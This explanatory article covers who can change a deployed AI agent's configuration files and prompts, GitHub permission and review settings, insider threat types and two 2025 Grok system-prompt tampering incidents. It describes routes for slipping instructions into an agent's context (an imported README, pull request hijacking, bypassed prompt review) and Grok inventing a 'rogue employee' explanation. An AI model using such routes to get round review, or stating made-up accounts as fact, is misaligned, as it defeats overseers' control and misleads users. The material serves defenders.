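# Who can change a deployed AI agent's configuration: access control and insider threats

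## What is an agent's configuration, and why does write access to it matter?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to open files, run commands or query other services. The result of each call affects the next. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, do this inside a programmer's project. An agent's behavior depends partly on the model's weights, which its developer fixed in training, and partly on text and settings that people supply afterwards. The agent's configuration is everything outside the weights that determines what instructions it receives, which tools it has and what it may do without asking. The harness is the software and configuration around the model. It runs the tools the model requests and assembles the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input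 each time it runs.

Someone can change an agent's configuration by editing a text file, without retraining the model, and the next session starts from the new version. Many of a coding agent's configuration files sit in the same shared repository as the code. Chatbot operators can also keep the system prompt (the operator's instructions that come before the user's messages) in a repository. Who can change a deployed agent's behaviour therefore depends largely on who can edit these files. This makes it a problem of access control, which means deciding which principals (people, accounts, bots or programs that can hold a permission) may do what. The rules have to deal with outsiders as well as insiders, who are people that use their authorised access, on purpose or by mistake, against the organisation's rules or interests.

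### Repository terms

A repository is a folder of files and a record of every change to them. Most software projects keep that record with a program called Git and host the shared copy on a service such as GitHub. Each entry in the record, called a commit, contains changes to one or more files, along with an author, a date and a short message. Cloning a repository means downloading a copy of it, including the agent's configuration files.

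A branch is a line of commits that can grow separately from the rest, so a developer can work on a feature without disturbing colleagues. The default branch, often named "main", holds the version that people normally use. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Others can read and discuss the changes before someone with permission merges them.

A fork is one owner's copy of another owner's repository. On a public project, a stranger can usually make a fork, change anything in it, and open a pull request against the original. The stranger doesn't need write permission on the original, because someone else has to do the merge.

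Programs also work on repositories. A continuous integration (CI) pipeline, for example, is a set of automated jobs that test, build or release the code in response to events such as a new commit or pull request. Like other programs, these jobs identify themselves with a token, a credential that grants stated permissions. Anyone who obtains the token can use those permissions.

### From launch to first action

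Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in `shop/api`, a folder in the `shop` repository. The program looks for instruction files, which contain text that an agent loads as standing instructions, and settings files, which hold machine-readable entries such as permission rules. Anthropic documents four places for instruction files, and its *Settings files and precedence* describes four matching places for settings files.

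| Scope | Instruction file | Settings file | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | a managed `CLAUDE.md` in a system folder | `managed-settings.json`, or an online admin console | everyone to whom the organisation deploys it |
| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.claude/settings.json` | one person, in every project |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` | `.claude/settings.json` | everyone who works from the repository, once somebody commits the file |
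| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md` | `.claude/settings.local.json` | one person, in one project |

Claude Code loads instruction files from the broadest scope to the narrowest: the organisation's, then the developer's own, then the project's. It looks for the project's files in the folder where it started and in the folders above it, and loads the outermost first. If it starts in `shop/api`, for example, it loads `shop/CLAUDE.md` before `shop/api/CLAUDE.md`. A `CLAUDE.local.md` loads after the `CLAUDE.md` in the same folder. All the text goes into the context without any file replacing another, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. Instruction files in folders below the starting one load only when the agent reads something there, so the configuration can grow during a session.

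Settings are ranked instead, so when two files set the same key, the value from the higher level applies. From highest to lowest, the levels are managed settings, the command line, the local file, the shared project file and the developer's user file. A value that the team has committed therefore overrides a developer's general preference, unless the developer sets an exception in the local file. Claude Code merges most lists, however. If the user's file allows one command and the project's file allows another, the merged list contains both. A file can add entries to such a list but cannot remove another file's entries. Some of the settings a project commits also take effect only after the user has trusted the folder.

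Before the developer types anything, the agent also receives, according to Anthropic, its own notes from earlier sessions, the names of outside tools, and descriptions of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a task. The outside tools come from MCP server declarations, which tell the agent which tool programs to start. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic documents that a project's declarations are stored in a file named `.mcp.json`. This file, too, can be kept in the repository. The harness adds the working directory and operating system and, according to Anthropic, puts the Git branch, status and recent commits at the end of the system prompt.

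Now the developer asks for a fix to a failing login test, and the model asks to run the test command. The harness checks the request against the permission rules. An allow rule lets the command run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule prompts the developer for approval. If the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again" at such a prompt, Claude Code saves the approval as a new allow rule in the local settings file, so the first action of a session can change the configuration. Claude Code also watches its settings files and quickly applies most edits made elsewhere, including changes to permissions, to the running session.

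### Text that advises and entries that bind

Some of the files in the table guide the model, while others control what the harness does. An instruction file is text the model reads. Anthropic describes its content as context, with no guarantee that Claude will comply strictly, and recommends it for code style and behavioural guidance. The harness applies permission rules whatever the model decides. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. An MCP server declaration also makes the harness start a program. Write access to a hook is therefore closer to being able to run a command on a colleague's machine than to being able to advise the agent.

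Developers often write rules in prose that they seem to want enforced. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, extracted 4,661 candidate lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never" from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether Claude Code already had a built-in control that could apply the whole rule without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidates. On the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%), and on the loosest, about 16% did. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no matching control, because the built-in controls check commands and paths and cannot inspect a commit for secrets.

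These percentages count the controls available, whether or not anyone has switched them on, so some teams will have less protection than the figures suggest. Other teams will have more, because Yan left hooks out of the count, since most of them need code. The extraction also caught only 66.3% of the eligible rules, and the files came from GitHub's relevance-ranked search rather than a random sample.

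The result still matters for write access because, where no other control enforces a written rule, anyone who can delete the rule can remove the safeguard. Yan cites some evidence from earlier work that a single sentence can matter this much. Removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0 to 17.1%. The same work rated the deny lists (lists of forbidden commands) that ship with products as 69.0 to 98.6% fragile, so they are not reliable, though they are a stronger barrier than written instructions.

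### Why the same sentence has more force in some files

Advisory text comes in grades too. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined twelve harnesses, among them Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to find out which sources each one loads and how it labels them. They describe a context source as a triple,

S = (s, ρ, σ),

where s is the content, ρ the role and σ the scope. The content is the text itself.

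The role is the label under which text reaches the model. OpenAI defines five, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Model providers have trained their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict, and to treat instructions from a low role with more caution when they call for a risky operation. A web page that the agent fetches arrives as tool output, which has the lowest priority.

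The scope of a text determines how far it reaches and how long it lasts. Li and colleagues order the scopes as user > project > session: user-scoped text enters every project the user opens, project-scoped text enters every session in one project, and session-scoped text disappears when the agent stops. An organisation's managed files reach further still because they apply to many users. Sources also differ in their lifecycle, since some load only at launch and others load while the agent is working.

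Based on the roles and scopes that Li and colleagues recorded, the sentence "Skip the integration tests" would enter the context as follows when put in different places. OpenCode and Goose are two other open-source agents.

| Where the sentence stands | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a tool, in OpenAI's message format | tool | session |
| `AGENTS.md` in the project, loaded by Codex | user | project |
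| `AGENTS.md` in the project, loaded by OpenCode | developer | project |
| `AGENTS.md` in the project, loaded by Goose | system | project |
| `AGENTS.md` in the user's own Goose folder | system | user |

The three middle rows can all describe the same file. When a developer with permission to edit a project's `AGENTS.md` changes it, the text gets the user role if a colleague runs Codex and the system role if another colleague runs Goose. Repository permissions cannot account for this difference because they apply to accounts, branches and file paths, while each harness assigns the role later, on each person's machine. The role given to skills also varies, with seven of the twelve harnesses loading skill names and descriptions in the system role and Claude Code loading them in the user role.

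Models are trained to follow this ranking, but they can fail to do so. The researchers also partly reconstructed the ranking themselves. Anthropic states that system instructions take precedence over conflicting user instructions but publishes no full hierarchy like OpenAI's, and Li and colleagues inferred Google's order from documents about how Gemini was trained. The table covers particular versions, and the makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released new ones in response to the findings, which concerned attacks that move text from a weaker role into a stronger one. Anthropic independently confirms that Claude Code receives the content of `CLAUDE.md` as a user message after the system prompt.

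Permission rules are not part of this ranking. The harness applies them without involving the model, so an instruction in the text is never as binding as a deny rule, whatever its role. To judge how much a proposed change matters, a reviewer needs to know whether the harness will enforce it or run it, and, if it is only text, which role and scope it will get.

### How common instruction files are

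Instruction files are now common in popular software projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an `AGENTS.md` or a `CLAUDE.md` in the top folder of 6,006 of them, or 26.3%. The sample was every repository that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages with at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and a change within the previous 90 days, excluding forks and archived projects. The share was 23.2% in the least-starred tier and 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars, and it varied by language from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Counting other formats raises the overall share only to 29.1%.

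Earlier studies, which screened different populations and used different definitions, found adoption rates from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of repositories that already used agents. Zarzycki's figure shows only that these projects contain instructions an agent could load, not that anyone runs an agent in them. It may also understate the amount of configuration, because the census did not count settings, hooks, MCP server declarations or instruction files in subfolders.

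The median repository has 818 words of instructions in these files. Nearly all of the instruction sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule, and an estimated 79.3% contain rules about the agent's own conduct. Projects had edited 81.8% of the sets after creating them. So for most adopters, changing what the agent loads is a routine part of working on the project, whether a person or an agent makes the commit.

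Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 have a `CLAUDE.md` that defers to `AGENTS.md`, and only 598 keep separate content in each. A typical example is *CLAUDE.md* from QEMU, an open-source project that emulates computer hardware. It has a line directing the agent to read and follow `AGENTS.md`, plus a short rule on how commits should credit the model. Zarzycki notes that Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` directly since 18 September 2026. A project that restricts edits to `CLAUDE.md` but not `AGENTS.md` may therefore leave most of the agent's instructions unprotected.

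### Effective writers

An effective writer is a principal that can change the configuration an agent loads, by any route, whether or not anyone granted it write permission.

Ana and Ben maintain the public repository `shop`, and only they have write permission. Their `CLAUDE.md` has a line that imports the project's README, the introductory page for human readers. Such imports are normal, and Anthropic uses a README import as one of its own examples. When Claude Code launches, it expands the import and loads the full README into its context along with the instructions in `CLAUDE.md`.

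Chloe has no permissions in `shop`. She finds an error in the README's installation steps, corrects it in her fork, adds a sentence on how to reset the database, and opens a pull request. Ben reviews it as documentation, finds it accurate and merges it. Once the developers update their copies, their agents load Chloe's sentence at every launch, although the history of `CLAUDE.md` shows no change.

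The permission system required Ben to approve the change, and he did, but he was judging whether the steps were right for a human reader and didn't consider what an agent might do with them. Two people have write permission, but at least three can effectively change the configuration, and in principle so can anyone who writes a README correction good enough for Ana or Ben to accept. Imported files can import others, to a depth of four, so the people who edit any file in that chain can also change the configuration.

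How much an effective writer can do depends on what checks an edit must pass before the next session loads it. Chloe needed Ben to merge her edit. If `CLAUDE.md` also imports `package.json`, a bot that updates the dependencies is also an effective writer. If the project lets that bot merge its own updates, no person reviews the change.

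## Who inside an organisation is allowed to change it, and how are those permissions set?

Most people inside an organisation who can change an agent's files do so through an ordinary developer account, and the service that hosts the repository controls what each account may do. On GitHub, administrators give people roles and add rules about how changes reach the default branch. The roles apply to agent files and other files alike, so anyone who may edit the code may also edit `CLAUDE.md`, unless an administrator has set a rule that covers it.

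### Roles and default permissions

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles. Each one includes the powers of the roles above it in this table.

| Role | What it adds for someone who wants to change an agent's files |
|---|---|
| Read | Copy the repository into a fork, open a pull request from it, comment on other pull requests |
| Triage | Label and close other people's pull requests, ask people to review them |
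| Write | Push commits, give approvals that count, merge pull requests, name code owners and act as one |
| Maintain | Change some of the repository's settings, push to protected branches |
| Admin | Give others access, create and remove protection rules, merge without any approval |

Someone with read access needs another person to merge a change, but someone with write access can push a new hook straight to the default branch unless another rule prevents it. Colleagues then receive the hook the next time they update their copies.

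The list of people with a role in a repository can leave out others who are able to change it. Organisation owners have admin rights in every repository the organisation owns. A repository can also have deploy keys, which are credentials for that one repository. GitHub warns that anyone with the private key keeps the access it grants, even after leaving the organisation, so a former employee who has a key with write access can still change the repository.

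Organisation owners also choose a base permission, which every member gets in every repository. If they set it to write, every member can push to every repository. According to GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization*, a higher role in a particular repository overrides the base permission, and changing the base permission affects existing members as well as new ones. Microsoft's *Managing enterprise access, permissions, and governance* suggests read as the default, with exceptions made case by case, but accepts write for small organisations and for those that trust everyone with every repository. Xygeni's *1.3.8 Ensure strict base permissions are set for repositories*, an automated check from a security vendor, rates a lax default as a critical problem.

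Some companies choose broad access anyway. iso (2024), a security engineer at the online marketplace Mercari, reports that developers there generally have write access to many repositories, including other teams' repositories. Mercari finds this convenient and relies on branch protection to stop unreviewed changes.

### Protected branches and rulesets

A protected branch accepts changes only under conditions an administrator has set. An administrator can require a pull request with a chosen number of approvals from people with write access, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Requiring one approval is therefore meant to involve a second person in every change.

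The reviewer can be anyone with write access, and may know nothing about hooks or MCP servers. If a reviewer who does understand them objects, GitHub blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. But if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless an administrator has limited who may do so.

GitHub's branch protection rules exempt administrators by default, so they can merge without approval unless someone turns on a setting that applies the rules to them too. Organisations on the free plan can protect branches only in public repositories, so anyone with write access to a private repository can push changes to its default branch without approval.

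The rules also cover only the branches they name. Anyone with write access can commit a changed `CLAUDE.md` to an unprotected branch, and a colleague who switches to that branch to test it will start the agent with the changed file.

In the older of GitHub's two systems for these rules, only one rule applies to a branch at a time, and a rule that names the branch exactly takes priority, according to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*. If an existing rule for `main` requires no approval and an administrator adds a strict rule for all branches, the existing rule still applies to `main`.

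The newer system uses rulesets, which GitHub's *About rulesets* defines as named lists of rules for one or more repositories. When several rulesets cover the same branch, the strictest setting applies, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets*. An organisation can set one ruleset for many repositories, and GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* notes that nobody can edit such a ruleset from the repository's own settings. A new ruleset starts out disabled, so GitHub may not be enforcing a ruleset that appears on the settings page.

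Each ruleset has a bypass list, which names the people and programs it does not bind. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* includes administrators, teams, apps and the whole write role among the eligible entries. Adding the write role would exempt most of the people the rules are meant to bind. In May 2026 GitHub began allowing individual users on the list, so an organisation no longer has to create a team to exempt one person (GitHub, 2026). An administrator can also limit a bypass to pull requests. The exempt person must then open a pull request, which leaves a record, but can merge it without waiting for anyone.

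GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a stricter option for private and internal repositories, a rule that blocks pushes by file path in the repository and all its forks. If the rule covers `.claude/settings.json`, nobody outside the bypass list can push a change to that file on any branch. They can't propose one through a pull request either, because they would first have to push it to a branch or fork.

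### Code owners

Required approval becomes more useful when the approver has to be someone who understands the file. A team can arrange this by listing file patterns and their owners in a file named CODEOWNERS. For the agent files from the earlier examples, it might read:

```
CLAUDE.md              @shop/agent-owners
AGENTS.md              @shop/agent-owners
/.claude/              @shop/agent-owners
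/.mcp.json             @shop/agent-owners
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @shop/agent-owners
```

By default, listing code owners for a file only requests their review. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, a merge waits for their approval only if an administrator has also required review from code owners. Otherwise, a colleague can merge a change to `CLAUDE.md` before any owner has looked at it. Even when review is required, approval from any one of the listed owners is enough.

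The last line of the example protects CODEOWNERS itself. Anyone with write access can edit that file, so GitHub advises teams to give it an owner. GitHub reads the version on the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request cannot remove its own reviewers. But if CODEOWNERS has no owner, someone can get one pull request merged that deletes the line for `CLAUDE.md`, then open another that edits `CLAUDE.md`.

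Small errors can also leave a file without the intended owner. When several patterns match, the last one applies, so adding `*.md @shop/docs-team` at the bottom of CODEOWNERS would make the documentation team the owner of both instruction files. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. Paths are case-sensitive. GitHub marks syntax errors when someone opens CODEOWNERS, but it cannot detect that a valid pattern misses a file the agent loads, such as a README that `CLAUDE.md` imports.

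A newer rule avoids some of these problems. GitHub introduced a ruleset entry that requires approvals from chosen teams for chosen files (*Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025) and later took it out of preview (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). Because the entry is in a ruleset, people with ordinary write access cannot edit it. It can require up to ten approvals from a team, whereas CODEOWNERS needs only one. If an administrator sets the number to zero, GitHub notifies the team but does not wait for its approval. The rule can name only teams, so it does not work in repositories that belong to a single user. GitHub presents it as an addition to CODEOWNERS.

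OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends this kind of protection for agents. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that any change to files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and those in the `.claude/` folder should need explicit approval, and suggests CODEOWNERS rules for them.

### Forty people with write access

Suppose 40 people have write access to a company's repository. Five are administrators who can bypass the rules, four others own the agent files, and the remaining 31 have neither role.

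Without branch protection, each of the 40 can change the configuration alone.

If the company requires one approval from anyone with write access, the five administrators can still act alone. The other 35 each need a partner, and any two of them can make a change together, which gives 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 possible pairs.

If a code owner must approve each change, two people from the group of 31 can no longer make one on their own, because neither is an owner. That leaves 130 pairs who can: 31 × 4 = 124 pairs of a non-owner and an owner, and 6 pairs of two owners, who can approve each other's changes.

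| Rule for the agent files | People who can act alone | Pairs of the other 35 who can act together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | (nobody needs a partner) |
| One approval from anyone with write access | 5 | 595 |
| One approval from a code owner | 5 | 130 |

If the company forgets to assign an owner to the CODEOWNERS file itself, any two of the 31 can remove the ownership lines in one pull request and change the agent files in a second. This adds 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs to the 130, bringing the total back to 595. The owner requirement then gives no protection against two people willing to open two pull requests.

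A pair is a less serious risk than a person who can act alone, since both members have to go along with the change. But an honest approver can approve it by overlooking one file in a long pull request. OWASP describes reviewers who concentrate on the change they asked for and miss the agent's edits to other files. It calls this the most common failure of review in agentic coding, though it gives no figures.

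### When an owner edits a colleague's pull request

The figure of five also depends on settings that the table leaves out. Suppose Dana is one of the four owners, and Eli, who is not an owner, has an open pull request. Dana has write access, so she can push her own commit to Eli's branch. GitHub stops only the author of a pull request from approving it, and the author is still Eli, so Dana can approve the pull request, including her own commit, and merge it.

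Iso describes this as a known weakness that security researchers call pull request hijacking. Eli might notice the extra commit, but perhaps nobody would if a bot had opened the pull request. So whenever a colleague has a suitable pull request open, the four owners can also act alone, which raises the number of people who can do so from five to nine. If one approval from anyone with write access were enough, all 40 could do it.

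GitHub has an optional setting for this, which requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. Dana's approval is then no longer enough for her own commit, and Eli still can't approve because he is the pull request's author, so she needs a third person. Each pair of Dana and a helper is already among the 130.

The setting checks only who made the most recent push. If Dana pushes a commit and Eli then pushes another, Dana's approval can count again even though the pull request contains her work. Requiring two approvals closes this gap, because Dana can give only one of them.

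An old approval can also apply to changes the reviewer never saw. If Dana approves a harmless edit by Eli, who then pushes a different one to the same pull request, Dana's approval still stands unless an administrator has set GitHub to dismiss approvals when the content changes. The rule requiring approval of the latest push helps only partly. According to GitHub, it leaves old approvals in place and requires a new one from anyone except the last person to push, so another non-owner could give it. GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals if a team is worried about pull requests being hijacked. But dismissal alone would not stop Dana from pushing a change to Eli's pull request and then approving it, so a team needs both settings.

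GitLab, a competing service that calls pull requests merge requests, has a setting in its paid tiers that stops anyone who has added commits to a merge request from approving it, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. Under this setting, Dana could not approve after adding a commit, even if someone else pushed last. Teams seem to have to switch it on, since an archived edition of the same page says that GitLab by default stops a merge request's author from approving it but allows people who added commits to do so. Companies that run their own copy of GitLab can enforce both restrictions on every project, and GitLab's *Merge request approvals* says that project maintainers then cannot lift them.

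All these counts apply only when both members of a pair are people. An automated job with permission to commit or approve changes can take the place of one of them, although GitHub has added a setting that stops its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving changes (GitHub, 2022).

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Two old principles of computer security help decide which numbers to reduce. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its work needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the classical principles that still hold for agents. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person can complete it.

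Suppose 15 of the 31 ordinary developers rarely work on this repository, and the company reduces their role to read. Without branch protection, the number who can act alone drops from 40 to 25. With code-owner approval the gain is smaller, because each of the 15 can still use read access to open a pull request from a fork for one of the four owners to approve. They can no longer approve other people's changes, push to colleagues' branches or edit the repository's automated jobs.

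Reducing the number of administrators does more. If three of the five become ordinary developers, only two people can change the agent alone. The number of pairs who can change it together rises by twelve, to 34 × 4 + 6 = 142, because the three now need a partner. That increase seems worth accepting to have three fewer people who can act alone.

Required approval separates writing a change from accepting it, but the administrators' bypass undoes that separation. If the company applies the rules to administrators too, nobody can merge a change to the agent files alone, though 36 × 4 + 6 = 150 pairs among all 40 can do it together. A repository administrator can still switch the rule off, merge the change and switch the rule back on. Moving the rule from the repository's settings into an organisation-level ruleset prevents this for people who administer only that repository, but organisation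 owners can still do it. Somebody has to be able to change the rules, so the company can only keep that group small and minimise its everyday reasons to use the power.

Separation of duties also helps against honest mistakes. A developer might add an overly broad allow rule to the shared settings file to get rid of a tiresome prompt. An owner who reviews the change may see that it would let every colleague's agent run the same commands without asking for permission.

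### What slower edits cost

Zarzycki found that most projects revise their instruction files after creating them. If each correction has to wait for one of four people, developers may keep using a bad instruction for longer, or put the correction in a local file that nobody else sees.

The rule on the latest push also causes delays. Houwing, in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*, points out that a reviewer who applies a suggestion to the code can no longer approve and merge it alone. If Dana corrects a spelling mistake in Eli's pull request, a third person has to approve it, though two people have already read it. *Allow author to approve own PR if someone else has committed*, a request on GitHub's community forum, describes a similar problem for authors. A developer starts a piece of work and falls ill, and a colleague finishes it. When the original developer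 returns, they know the code well but cannot approve it. The request adds that teams can run short of reviewers. In a project with two maintainers, like Ana and Ben's, every absence would stop the work. Iso makes a similar complaint about requiring two approvals, and suggests letting a bot give the second one when nothing about the pull request looks suspicious.

The UK Health Security Agency sets a standard for its own repositories in *Branch protection rules*. Its teams must require at least one approval for every change, dismiss old approvals, and have someone other than the person who made the latest push approve it. Review by code owners is optional, so each team decides whether the reviewer must be a specialist.

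For agent files, a sensible compromise may be to apply the strictest rules to the files that the harness enforces or runs, such as settings files with hooks and MCP server declarations. These will often change less frequently than instructions about code style. But this compromise is weaker when an instruction file contains the only statement of a security rule, as many did in Yan's sample. A team with such files could move those rules into a separate file with its own owner and import it from `CLAUDE.md`.

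Outsiders can't easily tell how many teams protect their agent files in any of these ways. Anyone can read a public project's CODEOWNERS file and rulesets, but according to Microsoft, only administrators can see the older branch protection rules. A researcher who finds an owner listed for `CLAUDE.md` therefore often can't tell whether a merge needs that owner's approval.

### Configuration outside the repository

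Branch rules and code owners apply to commits, so they don't cover configuration that an agent loads from somewhere else. A company may keep its customer-support chatbot's system prompt in a database or in a text field of an online console for building agents. Staff can then reword the prompt without releasing new software, and the chatbot can use the new text as soon as someone saves it. Whether a second person must approve the change depends on the database or console.

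Suppose the company with 40 developers runs such a chatbot. Six support managers can edit the prompt in the console, and two database administrators can write to the table where it is stored. The chatbot's server uses a database account that can write to every table. Eight people and one program can therefore each change the prompt alone, and the four owners of the agent files are never asked to review the change. An outsider who takes control of the server, or finds a flaw that lets visitors write to the database through it, can also change the prompt.

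In Surapani and colleagues' scheme, the operator is the organisation that configures an agent, chooses its tools and provides its credentials. It is a single layer of authority that includes all eight people and the server's account, so a policy that lets "the operator" set the prompt doesn't specify which of them may do it.

The same two principles still apply, but the company has to build the controls itself or choose a console that has them. The server only needs to read the prompt, so its account should not have write access to that table. The console could let the six managers draft a new prompt and require someone else to publish it. Or the company could keep the prompt in the repository and have an automated job copy each approved version into the database. The managers and database administrators would then have to lose their write access to the prompt, or they could still change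 it without a pull request. The job would keep its write access, so anyone who could edit the job could change the prompt.

Coding agents have configuration outside the repository too. Developers can edit their own user and local files without review, but this affects only their own sessions. Anthropic also lets companies manage organisation-wide settings in an online console. These settings affect many more people, and the repository's code owners do not control them.

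## What happens when an insider changes a deployed agent's prompt?

Even with roles and review rules, some staff need write access to an agent's configuration to do their jobs, and they can misuse it or make mistakes. This happened twice in under three months in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Both times, according to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without proper approval. Members of the public noticed before xAI explained anything.

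### Kinds of insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes a former employee who still has a working deploy key. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* sorts insider threats into the types below. The examples apply each type to an agent's configuration.

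| Type | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Knows the rules and ignores them | A developer in a hurry changes the live prompt without the review that company policy requires |
| Accidental | Makes a mistake | A developer pastes a test instruction into the live prompt |
| Intentional | Acts for personal gain or out of a grievance | An employee who is about to leave tells the support chatbot to recommend a competitor |
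| Collusive | Works with an outsider | An employee takes money to add an outsider's MCP server declaration |
| Third-party | Has access as a contractor or vendor | The agency that maintains the chatbot rewords its prompt without telling the client |

Security vendors often use a simpler division into malicious, careless and compromised insiders, where a compromised insider is an employee whose account an attacker has taken over. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust uses this division in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), and Rex Booth of SailPoint uses much the same one in Security Magazine. CISA has no separate type for compromised insiders, and treats someone who opens an infected email attachment as an accidental insider. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) likewise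 defines insider threats as either malicious or unintentional.

The extra category is useful for agent configuration because an attacker with a developer's token can push a new hook under that developer's name. In the repository's history, the commit looks the same as one the developer made by mistake or out of spite. Booth says legitimate credentials in general make it very hard to tell malice, error and a stolen account apart.

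Required approval works even when nobody knows what led to a change, because a second person sees it whether the account's owner was tired, was angry or had their password stolen.

CISA revised its longer guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Press accounts disagree about what the guide now says about AI. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that it warns that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, while SecureWorld reports that its material on AI covers only the use of AI to deceive employees. Neither account mentions changes to prompts or instruction files.

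### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, and within days the chatbot was embarrassing the company. Users shared answers in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok had also described Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation.

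By 23 February, X users had found another new line in the prompt, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was among the instructions for using search results, so for a short time Grok ignored such sources when it searched. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users could read the prompt, which seems to be how they found the change.

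Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X. He wrote that an employee who thought it would help had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Babuschkin added that xAI had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

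If this is right, the employee was a careless insider. CISA's terms would make the change negligent if the employee knew that prompt changes needed approval, and accidental otherwise. The death-penalty fix makes the story more plausible because xAI was already responding to bad publicity that week with quick additions to the prompt, and a new employee might have thought another would be welcome.

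However, the accounts of how the line got through are hard to reconcile. The Decoder also reports that xAI missed the change during a review before a larger update went live. Both accounts could be true if the employee added the line to the update without asking anyone and somebody else then reviewed the update. But letting an employee change the prompt alone is a different fault from having a reviewer overlook the line.

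Babuschkin wrote that the system was "working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open. In a post quoted by Windows Central, he said the company deliberately left them unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The Decoder points out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok including it in answers by accident. Openness helped people find the line, but only after it had reached users. In the posts quoted by the press, Babuschkin announced no new rule about who could change the prompt.

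### May 2025: an unauthorised modification

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies.

For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute that claim, according to VentureBeat. People had asked how often HBO had changed its name, what a baseball player had earned and what happened in a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok replies in public, so users could easily compare examples. CNBC reporters got similar answers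 when they tried it.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before issuing its statement late on 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the modification, but the statement does not give the time of the reversal.

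xAI acknowledged that the change had circumvented its existing code review for prompts. It promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change.

The statement did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the statement also did not explain why nobody at xAI noticed at first. Engadget adds that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved.

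xAI did not say in its statement that an employee made the change, although its promise to stop employees from bypassing review suggests it. The phrase "rogue employee", which VentureBeat quotes, came from one of Grok's replies. A chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt unless someone puts it in the context, and it can produce a plausible story without it. Platformer gives the same reason for distrusting the supposed text of the change, which Grok gave to a social scientist who asked. The evidence that a prompt edit was the cause is stronger. xAI admitted it, and two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media thought a prompt edit was the likely way to change a bot's answers so quickly and crudely.

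### How far to trust the explanations

Both accounts come from xAI, and no independent investigation of either incident is publicly known. xAI had reason to prefer a story about one person acting alone, because the alternatives were that its procedures were weak or its management had wanted the changes.

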